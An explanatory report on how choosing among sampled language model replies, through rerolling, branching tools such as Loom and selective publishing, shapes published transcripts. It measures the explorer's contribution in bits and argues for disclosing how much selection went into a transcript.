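# How choosing among sampled replies shapes published language model transcripts, and how to disclose it

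## How a conversation with a model becomes a published transcript

A language model transcript is a published record of text that a person obtained from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Transcripts appear as screenshots, blog posts, appendices to research papers and sometimes fiction, and readers often take them as evidence that a model is, for example, witty, frightened or politically slanted. A model can give a different reply each time someone puts the same question to it, so the person at the keyboard can ask again until a good reply turns up, continue from that one, and publish only the best stretch. The result still looks like an interview in which each speaker said each line once. In this report, the *explorer* is the person who makes these choices, and *curation* is all of the choosing together.

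How much the curation matters depends on how much the replies vary, and that comes down to the way a model writes.

### Drawing one token at a time

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word or a piece of one. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and "ChatGPT is great!" contains six tokens.

The *context* is all the text the model has to work from: any hidden instructions, the earlier turns, the latest question, and the reply so far. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the context. This loop repeats with the longer context until the software draws a token that marks the end of the text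 or the reply reaches a length limit. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, start from this loop when they describe language models as "multiverse generators", since every draw settles one of many ways the text could have continued. A complete reply or continuation produced by the loop is a *sample*.

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how adventurous the draws are. If token *i* has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

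$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Dividing by a small $T$ stretches the gaps between scores, and dividing by a large one squeezes them. Neo4j's *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from a database company, gives the figures for three candidate words:

| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
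| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Temperature never changes the ranking of candidate words, only how likely the lower-ranked ones are to be chosen. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico likewise explains that temperature affects how a model samples and doesn't change what the model has learned.

The middle row shows why two runs from the same context diverge. Two independent draws from it agree about half the time (0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51). After ten such positions, the chance that the two runs still match is roughly one in 800. In real text, the spread of probabilities varies from position to position. Reynolds and McDonell note that at some positions a model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, so two runs will rarely differ there. At other positions, many tokens are plausible. Once one run has written about a spaceman and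 the other about a toy, their contexts differ, which shifts all the later probabilities.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but repeated runs of the same prompt often still produce different texts. Horace He (2025), in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. The tiny differences that result can change which of two closely scored tokens ranks higher. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size,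 all 1,000 texts were identical.

When the software draws at random, it produces the random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the *seed*. The same seed with the same model, context and settings should give the same text, though hosts such as Together AI promise only a best effort. OpenAI's reference page for one of its programming interfaces, *Create chat completion*, now marks the seed setting as deprecated. Some companies are also withdrawing the temperature setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, programmers who call those models must leave the temperature out of their requests. An explorer who can't set the temperature can still ask for another reply.

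### Base models, chat models and hidden instructions

How varied the samples are also depends on the kind of model. Developers first train a model on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and a model with only this training is called a *base model*. It continues whatever document it is given, so it will complete half a recipe but may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam, instead of an answer. To get useful text from it, an explorer has to write the opening of a document that the wanted text would naturally continue. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to the collected essays of a writer who goes by Janus, gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. GPT-3 sorted a list of numbers better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial demonstrating Python's sort function.

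A *chat model* is a base model after further training to answer as an assistant. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs like those ranked higher. This stage produces the familiar assistant character and usually makes replies less varied. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) compares a model to a tree holding every text it could produce, with a fork at each token. The assistant corresponds to particular paths through the tree, while refusals, other characters and gibberish lie along others. An explorer who draws ten samples from a base model is therefore likely to have a more varied set to choose from than one who draws ten from a chat model, though a chat model can produce unusual replies too.

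Most chat models also work from a *system prompt*, instructions that whoever set up the application places before the conversation. OpenAI's reference page defines it as instructions the model should follow regardless of what the user writes (OpenAI calls these "developer messages" for its newer models). The system prompt is part of the model's context, but a transcript normally leaves it out and starts with the user's question. If the system prompt told the model to write like a gloomy poet, readers see gloomy replies and can't tell why.

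### Where the explorer chooses

An explorer makes choices at four points, and each of them can change what the reader ends up believing.

The explorer first chooses the prompt, which includes the question, its wording, the system prompt, and, for a base model, the whole opening of the document. The explorer then reads a reply and either accepts it or *rerolls*, which means discarding it and drawing another from the same context. If several replies are worth keeping, the explorer decides which *branch* to continue. A branch is one of several continuations from the same point. An explorer might follow three branches for a few turns each and abandon two of them when they become dull. Finally, the explorer chooses what to publish, which can be the whole surviving path or ten lines from the middle of it.

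All four appear in *Prophecies*, a literary work in Janus's collection. It consists of dated quotations about artificial minds, starting with real ones from history and moving on to generated ones dated in the future. The preface describes Janus as both prompter and curator: Janus picked real texts to feed to base models, generated candidate continuations, sifted them and assembled the final piece. It adds that a model also generated some of the quotations dated before the crossover, and that real quotations have been added to the later ones as those years passed. A reader with no prior knowledge of *Prophecies* could not tell the real quotations from the generated ones. This doesn't weaken it as fiction, but it makes the work a poor source for learning what GPT-3 was like.

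### The tree and the single line

Janus did the sifting with a program called Loom. Reynolds and McDonell describe the interface and the thinking behind it in their 2021 paper but don't use the name. *Multiverse Writing*, a blog post about the paper, points readers to the accompanying program, where the name appears. The explorer can pick any point in a text and request a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length. Loom attaches each one to that point as a separate node without overwriting any other text, and the explorer can click on any node and request more from there. Over an afternoon, the text grows into a tree, though most of its branches are never extended far.

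The GitHub page for socketteer's *loom* lists two main ways to view the resulting tree. The tree view shows the nodes and how they connect. The read mode shows a "linear story view", which presents the path from the root to a chosen node as continuous prose. Users can also save an edited version of a node as a sibling of the original, replace a single token with one of the model's top alternatives, and attach hidden "memory" that is added to the context at some nodes but not others. In read mode, a path that contains all of these changes looks the same as one the model wrote in a single pass.

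Loom saves its trees as files, so a complete record of a session, including rejected branches, is possible in principle. But Loom also lets users delete branches, and if they do so before saving, the file records only the branches they kept.

Later tools copied the design. The *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a popular note-taking program, generates several continuations at one keystroke and lists them side by side. It is meant for people who experiment with base models. Branching also has more ordinary uses. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) describes a system that lets programmers save a point in a chat, try an idea on a separate branch and return. In a test on 30 software engineering scenarios, branching cut the amount of text in the context by 58.1%, because abandoned experiments were kept out of it, and raised response quality by 2.5%. So an unpublished branch doesn't necessarily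 mean that someone is hiding something.

Ordinary chat products offer much of the same power in a less visible form. A regenerate button rerolls the last reply, and an edit button lets the user rewrite an earlier message and start a new branch from there. The window shows one version of the conversation at a time, so even if the product keeps older versions, a screenshot shows only the one on display. OpenLoom, a proposed common standard for Loom-style programs, contrasts them with standard chat interfaces because a Loom lets the user move among the alternatives without destroying any. The two kinds of program differ mostly in which versions they keep. Someone who presses regenerate fifteen times has selected about as heavily as someone who grows fifteen branches in Loom, but is less likely to have kept count.

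With a base model in Loom, a user can also keep the first half of a sentence and resample the second, whereas chat products mostly regenerate whole replies. The nearest equivalent for programmers is to supply the opening words of the model's reply, but Anthropic doesn't allow this on Claude Fable 5.2, and such requests return an error.

### Twenty continuations, five of them published

Suppose an explorer asks a chat model what happens to it when a conversation ends, and samples four replies. Three explain flatly that the model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. The fourth compares the end of a conversation to a letter that nobody posts. The explorer keeps the fourth reply, asks a follow-up question about the letter, samples four more replies, and keeps the saddest. The explorer repeats this for three more rounds.

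The model has now written twenty replies. At 100 words each, that makes 2,000 words, of which the explorer publishes 500, along with five short questions. The published text reads smoothly because the model wrote each later reply with the earlier choices in its context, so the image of the letter returns and develops as it would in an essay by a single writer. The earlier choices also affect which replies the model is likely to write next, so a series of small selections can add up to a large one. A reader can't tell from the text whether the explorer discarded fifteen replies, none, or 500. Generating large numbers of replies is easy, since OpenAI's interface will return up to 128 for a single request.

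The twenty replies are a small fraction of what the explorer might have seen. Sampling four continuations at each of five points, and following every branch to the end, would produce 1,024 complete conversations, of which the explorer finished one. Some of the others would no doubt have been sad too, and many would probably have kept to the flat explanation about memory throughout.

The model wrote every word of the five replies. The explorer typed a few dozen words of questions and altered nothing. But only one of the first four replies had the melancholy that a reader will remember, and the reader sees it because a person preferred that reply. Whose text is it, then, and how much can it show about the model?

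## Steering a text by branching and rerolling

A user can steer a text a long way in a chosen direction without typing anything, because discarding unwanted continuations has much the same effect as asking for the wanted ones. Janus calls this method "manual iterative rejection sampling" and describes in detail how it works in practice in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay about using base models to extend a person's own thinking.

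### Draw several, keep one, repeat

Rejection sampling is a standard technique in statistics. A program makes random draws, checks each one against a test, and keeps only those that pass. If a fraction $q$ of all draws would pass, the program needs $1/q$ draws on average to get one. The chance that $N$ draws include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

In Janus's version, a person's judgement replaces the test. The model writes $N$ continuations of the text so far, and Janus reads them and picks one to extend. Janus then chooses the next branching point, usually at most a paragraph later, and generates new continuations from there. $N$ varies because Janus keeps generating until a continuation is good enough, which takes fewer than five on average but can take 100 or more. By the formula above, if the model writes a certain kind of continuation one time in ten, five continuations have a 41% chance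 of including one of that kind. If the model writes it one time in a hundred, 100 continuations have a 63% chance.

Working in short steps matters even more than the number of draws. Suppose an explorer wants ten consecutive paragraphs with a quality that one paragraph in ten has. Sampling complete ten-paragraph drafts would take ten billion drafts on average to get one that qualifies. Choosing paragraph by paragraph would take about ten draws per paragraph, or 100 in all, which a patient person can read in an afternoon.

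A person can choose between continuations based on any difference between them. Janus began by selecting for quality, because GPT-3's first attempt was usually far worse than the best of several. But continuations also differ in who enters the story, what they know and what happens next, so picking one determines the plot as well as the style. Janus reports writing very little in most sessions, often no more than a word or the first half of a sentence. The largest resulting tree was about 10,000 pages long and its longest branch about 300, so someone who read only that branch would see about 3% of the text.

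Loom got its name from this way of working. In 2020 Janus was generating stories on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3, through a home-made interface that showed up to a dozen continuations at once. In one story, a character broke off from a fight to talk about a "Loom of Time". Janus branched the story and nudged another character to ask about it. Further down one of the branches, the model produced an operating manual for the device, including its user interface, and Janus later built a real one. Janus is sure that the manual would not have appeared without all the earlier choices, but did not choose or expect a manual. Janus had been selecting for some kind of revelation about how to navigate many versions of a text, and the form it took came from the model. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how selection can strongly influence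 a text while leaving much of its content to the model.

### Why the choices compound

Each passage the explorer keeps stays in the context and influences the next draw. According to *Cyborgism*, this happens because every token a model writes becomes evidence about how the document should continue. A wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely, because the document now looks like one that contains wrong answers. A melancholy paragraph makes further melancholy more likely for the same reason. The explorer's second choice is therefore among continuations that already resemble the first, so it takes fewer draws to go further in that direction.

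Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a related effect. They use a quantity they call the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

$$B = e^{H/N}$$

Here $N$ is the length of the text in tokens and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain the whole text is before the model writes it. A model that always had four equally likely next tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In samples of 50 outputs per prompt from several models, on tasks from exam questions to stories, the branching factor usually fell as a text got longer. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the decline doesn't depend on the text having a plot or an argument.

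To find the cause, the researchers replaced the opening of a model's own output with random tokens from outside and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the substitution, then declined again as the model added more of its own text. An explorer can therefore let a model run on from its own output, which tends to narrow what it will write next, or widen the range again by putting something unexpected into the context. The experiment shows that a model's earlier output restricts what comes later, which makes early choices matter so much. It counts plausible tokens and doesn't measure tone, so it can't show that a sad text stays sad.

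The same work gives a reason to branch early. Yang and colleagues took answers to exam questions from a model trained to reason at length, cut them off at the 25th or 200th token, and had the model write a new continuation. Accuracy dropped substantially. This suggests that a late branch may either change little or make the text less coherent. Explorers needn't treat this as a rule, since fiction has no correct answers and Janus branches all the way through a text.

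### The making of "Language Ex Machina"

"Language Ex Machina" is a long essay about language models that Janus posted on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's base model code-davinci-002 had generated it about a year earlier. Janus prompted the model with the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code" and the character that begins a quotation in the forum's formatting, so the text opens with a quotation, attributed to the novelist William Gibson. It continues for thousands of words about probability, time and the Tower of Babel.

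Janus put a disclosure at the top but hid it so that readers could choose whether to read it first, and warned that doing so would change the experience. In it, Janus names the model, gives the starting prompt, and reports curating the text on Loom and making "occasional small interventions and edits". Janus also warns that some statements in the text are false and most of the links lead nowhere.

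Janus's disclosure is unusually frank about the aim, which was to find a path to certain concepts that they had never seen in writing but were convinced existed. Janus later wrote up some of these concepts in an essay called *Simulators*. "Everything here was admitted intentionally with something like a destination in mind," Janus writes. Janus also refused to continue from any passage that made no sense, partly because, through the compounding effect, it would have harmed the passages after it.

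A reader can learn what Janus was selecting for. The disclosure doesn't give the number of continuations Janus read or mark which words Janus typed, so the reader can't tell how much selection the text required.

A passage near the middle of the essay looks like a second disclosure, but it is part of the generated text. It describes an "analyst" who picked out significant passages, fed them back to the model, edited the result heavily and cut every irrelevant sentence. This contradicts the hidden note, in which Janus admits only to small edits. A reader who relied on the passage instead of the note would get the general procedure about right but the amount of editing wrong. A model can write a plausible account of how its text was produced, and an explorer may keep that account because it is well written.

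Readers of the forum post disagreed about the result. One recognised it as a machine's work because a quotation attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman didn't sound like him. Another took the style for ordinary academic prose and suspected nothing until well into the essay. A third objected that selection only works when the raw output contains something worth finding, and that this output didn't. In reply to a more admiring reader, Janus said the content was very much their own, although they had written almost none of the words.

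### Rerolling a chat until it is warm

Janus was steering on purpose and said so. Many people who talk to chat models do something similar without thinking of it as steering. Someone may spend weeks building a rapport with a model and then ask whether it enjoys the conversations. If it replies stiffly that it is an AI without feelings, they may see the reply as a glitch or a company's filter and press regenerate. If the next reply is warm, they carry on from there, perhaps feeling that they have reached the real character.

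Research on AI companions has found people shaping replies in more visible ways. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts by users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. About 6% of the posts (1,441) discussed how to train a character to behave as the user wanted. One user advised editing a reply slightly towards the desired one, which should bring the next reply closer to it. The advice is sound, but the edit only changes the context and doesn't train the model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes members who constantly correct their companion's replies, asking for something "more grounded, emotionally real", for example, and see this as building the relationship. A reroll has the same kind of effect as these corrections, but it requires no typing and leaves nothing in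 the visible conversation.

A few rerolls per turn can greatly raise the chance of a one-sided transcript. Suppose half of a model's replies are warm and half are cold, and each reply is independent of the ones before. The chance of ten warm replies in a row is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If the person rerolls each cold reply once, a turn ends cold only when both draws are cold, so it ends warm 75% of the time, and the chance of ten in a row rises to 5.6%. With up to three rerolls per turn, it is 52%.

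The replies aren't actually independent, because a warm reply in the context makes another one more likely. The last column of the table adds a modest, made-up version of this effect, in which the chance of a warm reply starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points with each warm reply.

| Rerolls allowed per turn | Chance that the first turn ends warm | Ten warm turns, independent replies | Ten warm turns, warmth builds up |
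|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 75% | 5.6% | 35% |
| 3 | 94% | 52% | 85% |

If the replies are independent, a person who allows three rerolls per turn will use about nine per conversation, on average. Someone who rerolls nine times in an hour of chatting could easily forget doing so, and would probably be sincere in saying that the model was affectionate throughout.

The model in the example is warm 50% of the time, but a reader of the transcript who assumed there had been no rerolls would greatly overestimate that rate. Without rerolls, ten warm replies out of ten would be good evidence that the model is warm at least 74% of the time, since a model with a lower rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

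### What selection can't find

Selection only picks from what the model writes, so it fails when the model practically never writes the wanted thing. An extreme case comes from Smith, in *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, who ran tens of thousands of trials on five Claude models in early 2026. The task was to choose a random given name. With the plainest version of the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100. An explorer who wanted any other name could have rerolled all afternoon. (Strictly, 100 identical answers leave room for other names to turn up as much as 3% of the time.)

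Changing the prompt worked much better than rerolling, though not reliably. Across all five models, Smith got 288 different names with the request alone, and nearly 800 in the best trials that put a few random words or characters before it. But Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row when each request began with a new string of 32 random characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Amara" all 105 times when asked to imagine all the women's names in history as a flat distribution and pick one at random. In the next generation of models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each chose as if from about 79 equally likely names, compared with about 22 for Sonnet 4.5.

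Conversations are probably not quite this repetitive, because a name is very short and this one had to follow a rigid format. It is still unclear how much a chat model's longer replies vary.

Janus found that they could control any feature of a text, but only a limited number at the same time. If one continuation in ten has the right mood and one in ten has the right plot turn, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred has both. An explorer choosing among five continuations therefore has to leave most features to chance.

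### How much chat models vary

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 replies to each request from each model, at temperature 1. They converted the replies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared them in pairs. Two replies with almost the same meaning score close to 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's 50 replies to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. For example, two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a self-help page, returned the same one word for word.

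The figure of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how high two really different replies to the same request would score. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of replies to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they concede in their revised text that this only gives a sense of the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison, using replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. A good part of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

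In the later study, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the replies used a river. The rest used sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, glaciers and many other rare images. Some replies offered several metaphors, but among those that gave only one, the river's share was 85%. At that rate, an explorer who wants something else would need about seven draws on average. That is feasible, though the figure pools all 15 models, and some of them may offer little besides the river.

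Training is responsible for much of the narrowing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had versions of one model family from successive stages of training continue the same poems. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between continuations. The base model scored 45.4%, the version trained on example replies scored 20.8%, and the version further trained on people's preferences scored 10.8%. In another test, they gave a chat model the opening words "Without a goodbye," and asked for a short story. All three stories they print continue with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving a cold side of the bed.

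Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to the people who rate replies during training. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to give the higher overall score to the more typical one, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Training on such ratings has a predictable effect. Among replies that are equally good in other respects, the trained model's probability for a reply $y$ is proportional to a power of the base model's:

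$$p_{\text{chat}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the raters prefer typical replies, and $\beta$ is how strongly the penalty holds the trained model close to the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which favours common replies in the same way as lowering the temperature. Suppose a base model gives three kinds of reply 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 2$, the chat model gives them 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. An explorer would need about ten draws from the base model to get the rarest kind, and about 46 from the chat model.

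Yang and colleagues found the same narrowing at the level of single tokens. The chat models they tested usually had a half to a fifth as many plausible next tokens as the corresponding base models. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where this number, the branching factor, could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that drop reduces the number of possible openings from about 250,000 to two or three. This lack of variety is one reason Janus works almost entirely with base models.

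This narrowing doesn't always happen, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, a model can end up more varied than the text it is meant to match.

An explorer can also get some of the variety back by asking for it. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask for five replies at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In the poem test this kept diversity at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. For the "Without a goodbye" story it produced an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. The probability estimates may not be what helps, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. Schaeffer and colleagues got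 more varied metaphors by rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of the replies they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

If a model lists five replies in one message and the explorer picks one, a count of rerolls won't include that choice, because the explorer never pressed regenerate.

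### What heavy sampling turns up

Choosing among replies can produce flattering fakes, but it can also reveal behaviour that is otherwise easy to miss. Most people see one reply to each question, and most tests use a modest number of samples from a fixed list of prompts. Someone who reads thousands of continuations and follows up the odd ones will find things that don't appear in those smaller samples. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, Janus argues that such long, open-ended contact lets people notice strange behaviour that nobody would have thought to look for. Janus also claims that heavy users of GPT-3 knew in 2020 that the model reasons better when it writes out its steps, two years before this became widely known.

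Some evidence supports this. One of Janus's examples is mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same reply repeatedly. Janus wrote about it in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues cite that work first when introducing the problem. Measurements from the past two years have largely confirmed that something like it happens, though researchers disagree about how severe it is. Noticing it requires asking the same question many times and comparing the answers, because "Marcus" is a reasonable reply to any single request for a random name.

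Reading all the sampled replies differs from choosing one and continuing from it, though the same person may do both. Suppose a model gives an alarming reply once in a thousand tries. A tester who draws 100 samples has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a product that answers the same question a million times will give it about a thousand times. An explorer who finds that reply has found something real and possibly important. But if it came after forty choices, each of which pushed the context a little further in that direction, the published path shows only that the model can write it after that particular history. If the explorer kept the discarded continuations, they would give some idea of how unusual the reply was.

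## Measuring how much the selection contributed

Information theory gives a rough measure, in bits, of the explorer's share of a transcript. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Bits can measure the explorer's choices, the words the explorer types and the model's random draws, so all three can be compared.

### Bits of selection

Picking one sample out of $n$ carries at most $\log_2(n)$ bits. With eight samples the maximum is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the chosen one. (Is it among the first four? Is it in the first pair of the four that remain? Is it the first of that pair?)

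A choice reaches the maximum only if an onlooker who has read all the samples has no idea which one the explorer will keep. In general it carries

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits, where $p_i$ is the probability that the onlooker gives to sample $i$. Suppose seven of the eight replies are garbled. The onlooker is 90% sure that the explorer will keep the eighth, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest. The choice then carries only 0.75 bits. If all the samples are identical, like Opus 4.5's 100 replies of "Marcus", choosing among them adds nothing to the text.

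### How far the choosing moves the text

Bits of selection measure how hard an explorer's choices are to predict, not how much those choices change the published text. If an explorer always keeps the saddest of eight replies, an onlooker who knows this can predict nearly every choice, so the choices carry almost no bits. Yet the published text will be much sadder than what the model usually writes. Picking with an eight-sided die gives each choice the full three bits and leaves the published text no different from the model's ordinary output.

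To capture the effect on the text, one has to compare what gets published with what the model would have written anyway. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which I will simply call the shift:

$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$ in a single draw, and $q(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is published. A shift of zero means the choosing made no difference. The natural logarithm gives the shift in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

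For an explorer who keeps the best of $n$ samples by a fixed ranking, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D \le \ln(n) - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose everything the model might write is ranked from worst to best, and let $v$ be the fraction that ranks below a given reply. The best of $n$ samples ranks below that reply only if all $n$ do, which has probability $v^n$. The published reply therefore has density $nv^{n-1}$ at $v$, while a single draw has density 1. With eight samples, a reply at the very top is eight times as likely to be published as to appear in a single draw, and a median reply is a sixteenth as likely. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the published replies gives the formula.

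For eight samples the result is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits, well short of three bits. To reach three, the explorer would always have to publish a reply from the top eighth of the model's range, but about a third of the time a batch of eight contains no reply that good.

| Samples per choice | Bits of selection, at most | Shift in bits, at most | Chance that the pick beats a fresh draw, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
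| 2 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 80% |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.74 | 89% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.95 | 95% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.22 | 99% |

The last column comes from another result in the same paper. By the explorer's own ranking, the best of $n$ samples beats one new sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. Most of the improvement comes from the first few samples, and going from 20 to 100 adds only about four percentage points.

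Beirami and colleagues show that the formula for the shift, which many researchers had treated as exact, gives only an upper limit, and that this limit can be far too high. The formula assumes independent draws from the same context and a ranking without ties. It comes close to the true shift when every possible reply is very improbable, which is usually the case for long replies. If the model can write only two replies, each half the time, and the explorer prefers one of them, the shift can never exceed one bit, but the formula's value keeps growing with the number of samples. When the researchers asked one of Google's Gemma chat models for the capital of France, the formula's value was also much too high, even at around 20 samples.

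People don't rank replies as consistently as the proof assumes. For example, someone looking for the saddest reply may pick a funny one instead. But inconsistent choices change the output less than consistent ones do, so the formula still gives an upper bound on the selection's effect.

Many explorers don't draw a fixed batch at all, and simply reroll until they like what they see. If a fraction $w$ of the model's replies would satisfy them, the shift is exactly $\ln(1/w)$. Nobody knows $w$ in practice, but Beirami and colleagues prove that the number of draws is enough for an estimate. If the explorer accepts the $M$th reply, the estimate in nats is

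$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{M-1}$$

To make the estimate, the explorer only has to count the replies sampled for each one accepted. Accepting the first reply gives an estimate of zero, and accepting the fifth gives 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. The estimate for any single reply is very rough, but the errors tend to even out over a long session.

### Forty choices among eight

If an explorer builds a text from 40 passages, picking each from eight samples, the choices carry at most 40 × 3 = 120 bits of selection, and the shift is at most 40 × 1.74, or about 69 bits. Multiplying by 40 is valid even though each passage depends on the earlier ones, because Beirami and colleagues also prove a version of their ceiling for text selected block by block.

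These numbers are hard to interpret without comparing them with the information in typed text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the information in written English by having people guess a text one character at a time. The easier the next character is to guess, the less information it carries. He arrived at roughly one bit per character, and language models, which predict text in a similar way, give similar results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. A token is three or four characters, so this is also roughly one bit per character.

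At that rate, 120 bits is about 20 typed words and 69 bits is about a dozen. The explorer, who read 320 passages and discarded 280, contributed about as much information as one typed sentence.

The amount of information in each typed character varies, however. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models predict real text as they see more of the preceding text. With 100 characters of context, the estimates of bits per character were within Shannon's bounds, and they kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters. A sentence that someone types deep into a long conversation may carry less than one bit per character, because the earlier text makes much of it predictable. Poetry was harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, so a line of verse carries more bits per character.

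The model's random draws supply far more bits than either the choosing or the typing. A model with a branching factor of $B$ supplies $\log_2(B)$ bits per token. Suppose each of the 40 passages is 100 tokens long, or about 3,000 words in total. With a branching factor of 4, which is plausible for a base model, the draws supply 8,000 bits, compared with the explorer's 120. With a branching factor of 1.2, the lowest figure that Yang and colleagues highlight for the openings of chat models' replies, the draws supply only about 1,050 bits.

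The explorer's choices seem to count for more with a chat model because the model adds less. But a chat model's eight samples may all express the same thought, in which case 120 bits would overestimate the true figure by much more.

An explorer with access to the token probabilities can calculate the number of bits in a sample by adding up $-\log_2 p$ for every token, instead of guessing at a branching factor. Yang and colleagues show that, for long outputs, the average number of bits per token settles close to the model's average uncertainty over the course of the output.

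### Counting the prompt as well

The explorer also contributes the prompt, and Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to measure that part. They ask how surprising the output $y$ would be to a model that had not seen the prompt, and how surprising it is to one that has. The difference is the information that the prompt $x$ accounts for, and dividing by the total gives the human share:

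$$\phi = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(y) = -\log p(y)$$

$\phi$ is close to 1 when someone pastes in an essay and asks the model to polish it, because the prompt makes nearly all of the output predictable. It is low when someone asks for a poem and gives only a title. In two real ChatGPT conversations that the researchers printed, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative writing request 16.14%. They also showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which involved more human contribution, and the measure agreed with people's judgements 95.93% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because they used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

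The measure doesn't account for selection. A given poem gets the same score whether someone took it as the first reply or chose it after rerolling 100 times, because the prompt is the same. Xie and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that selecting and compiling may add significant creative input.

The shift fits into the formula because it is also a difference between two levels of surprise. Suppose a text contains 1,300 bits and the prompt accounts for 300 of them, which makes $\phi$ 23%. If choosing among eight replies 40 times shifted the output by another 69 bits, the human share would rise to about 28%. Nobody seems to have tested this extension against people's judgements, and all the uncertainty in the shift carries over to it.

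### Gwern's accounting for one image

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern (2025) applied the same kind of bookkeeping to the picture on the error page of Gwern's website, which shows an eye staring out of a jar inside an alchemist's circle. Gwern made it with Midjourney, an image generator that offers four candidates at a time, and listed everything that went into it except the quotation it accompanies.

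| Contribution | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings that taught Midjourney Gwern's taste | 13 |
| A style reference, one of perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| A text prompt of about 40 characters, at half a bit each | 20 |
| 5 to 10 rounds of choosing the best of four | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the image | 2.1 |
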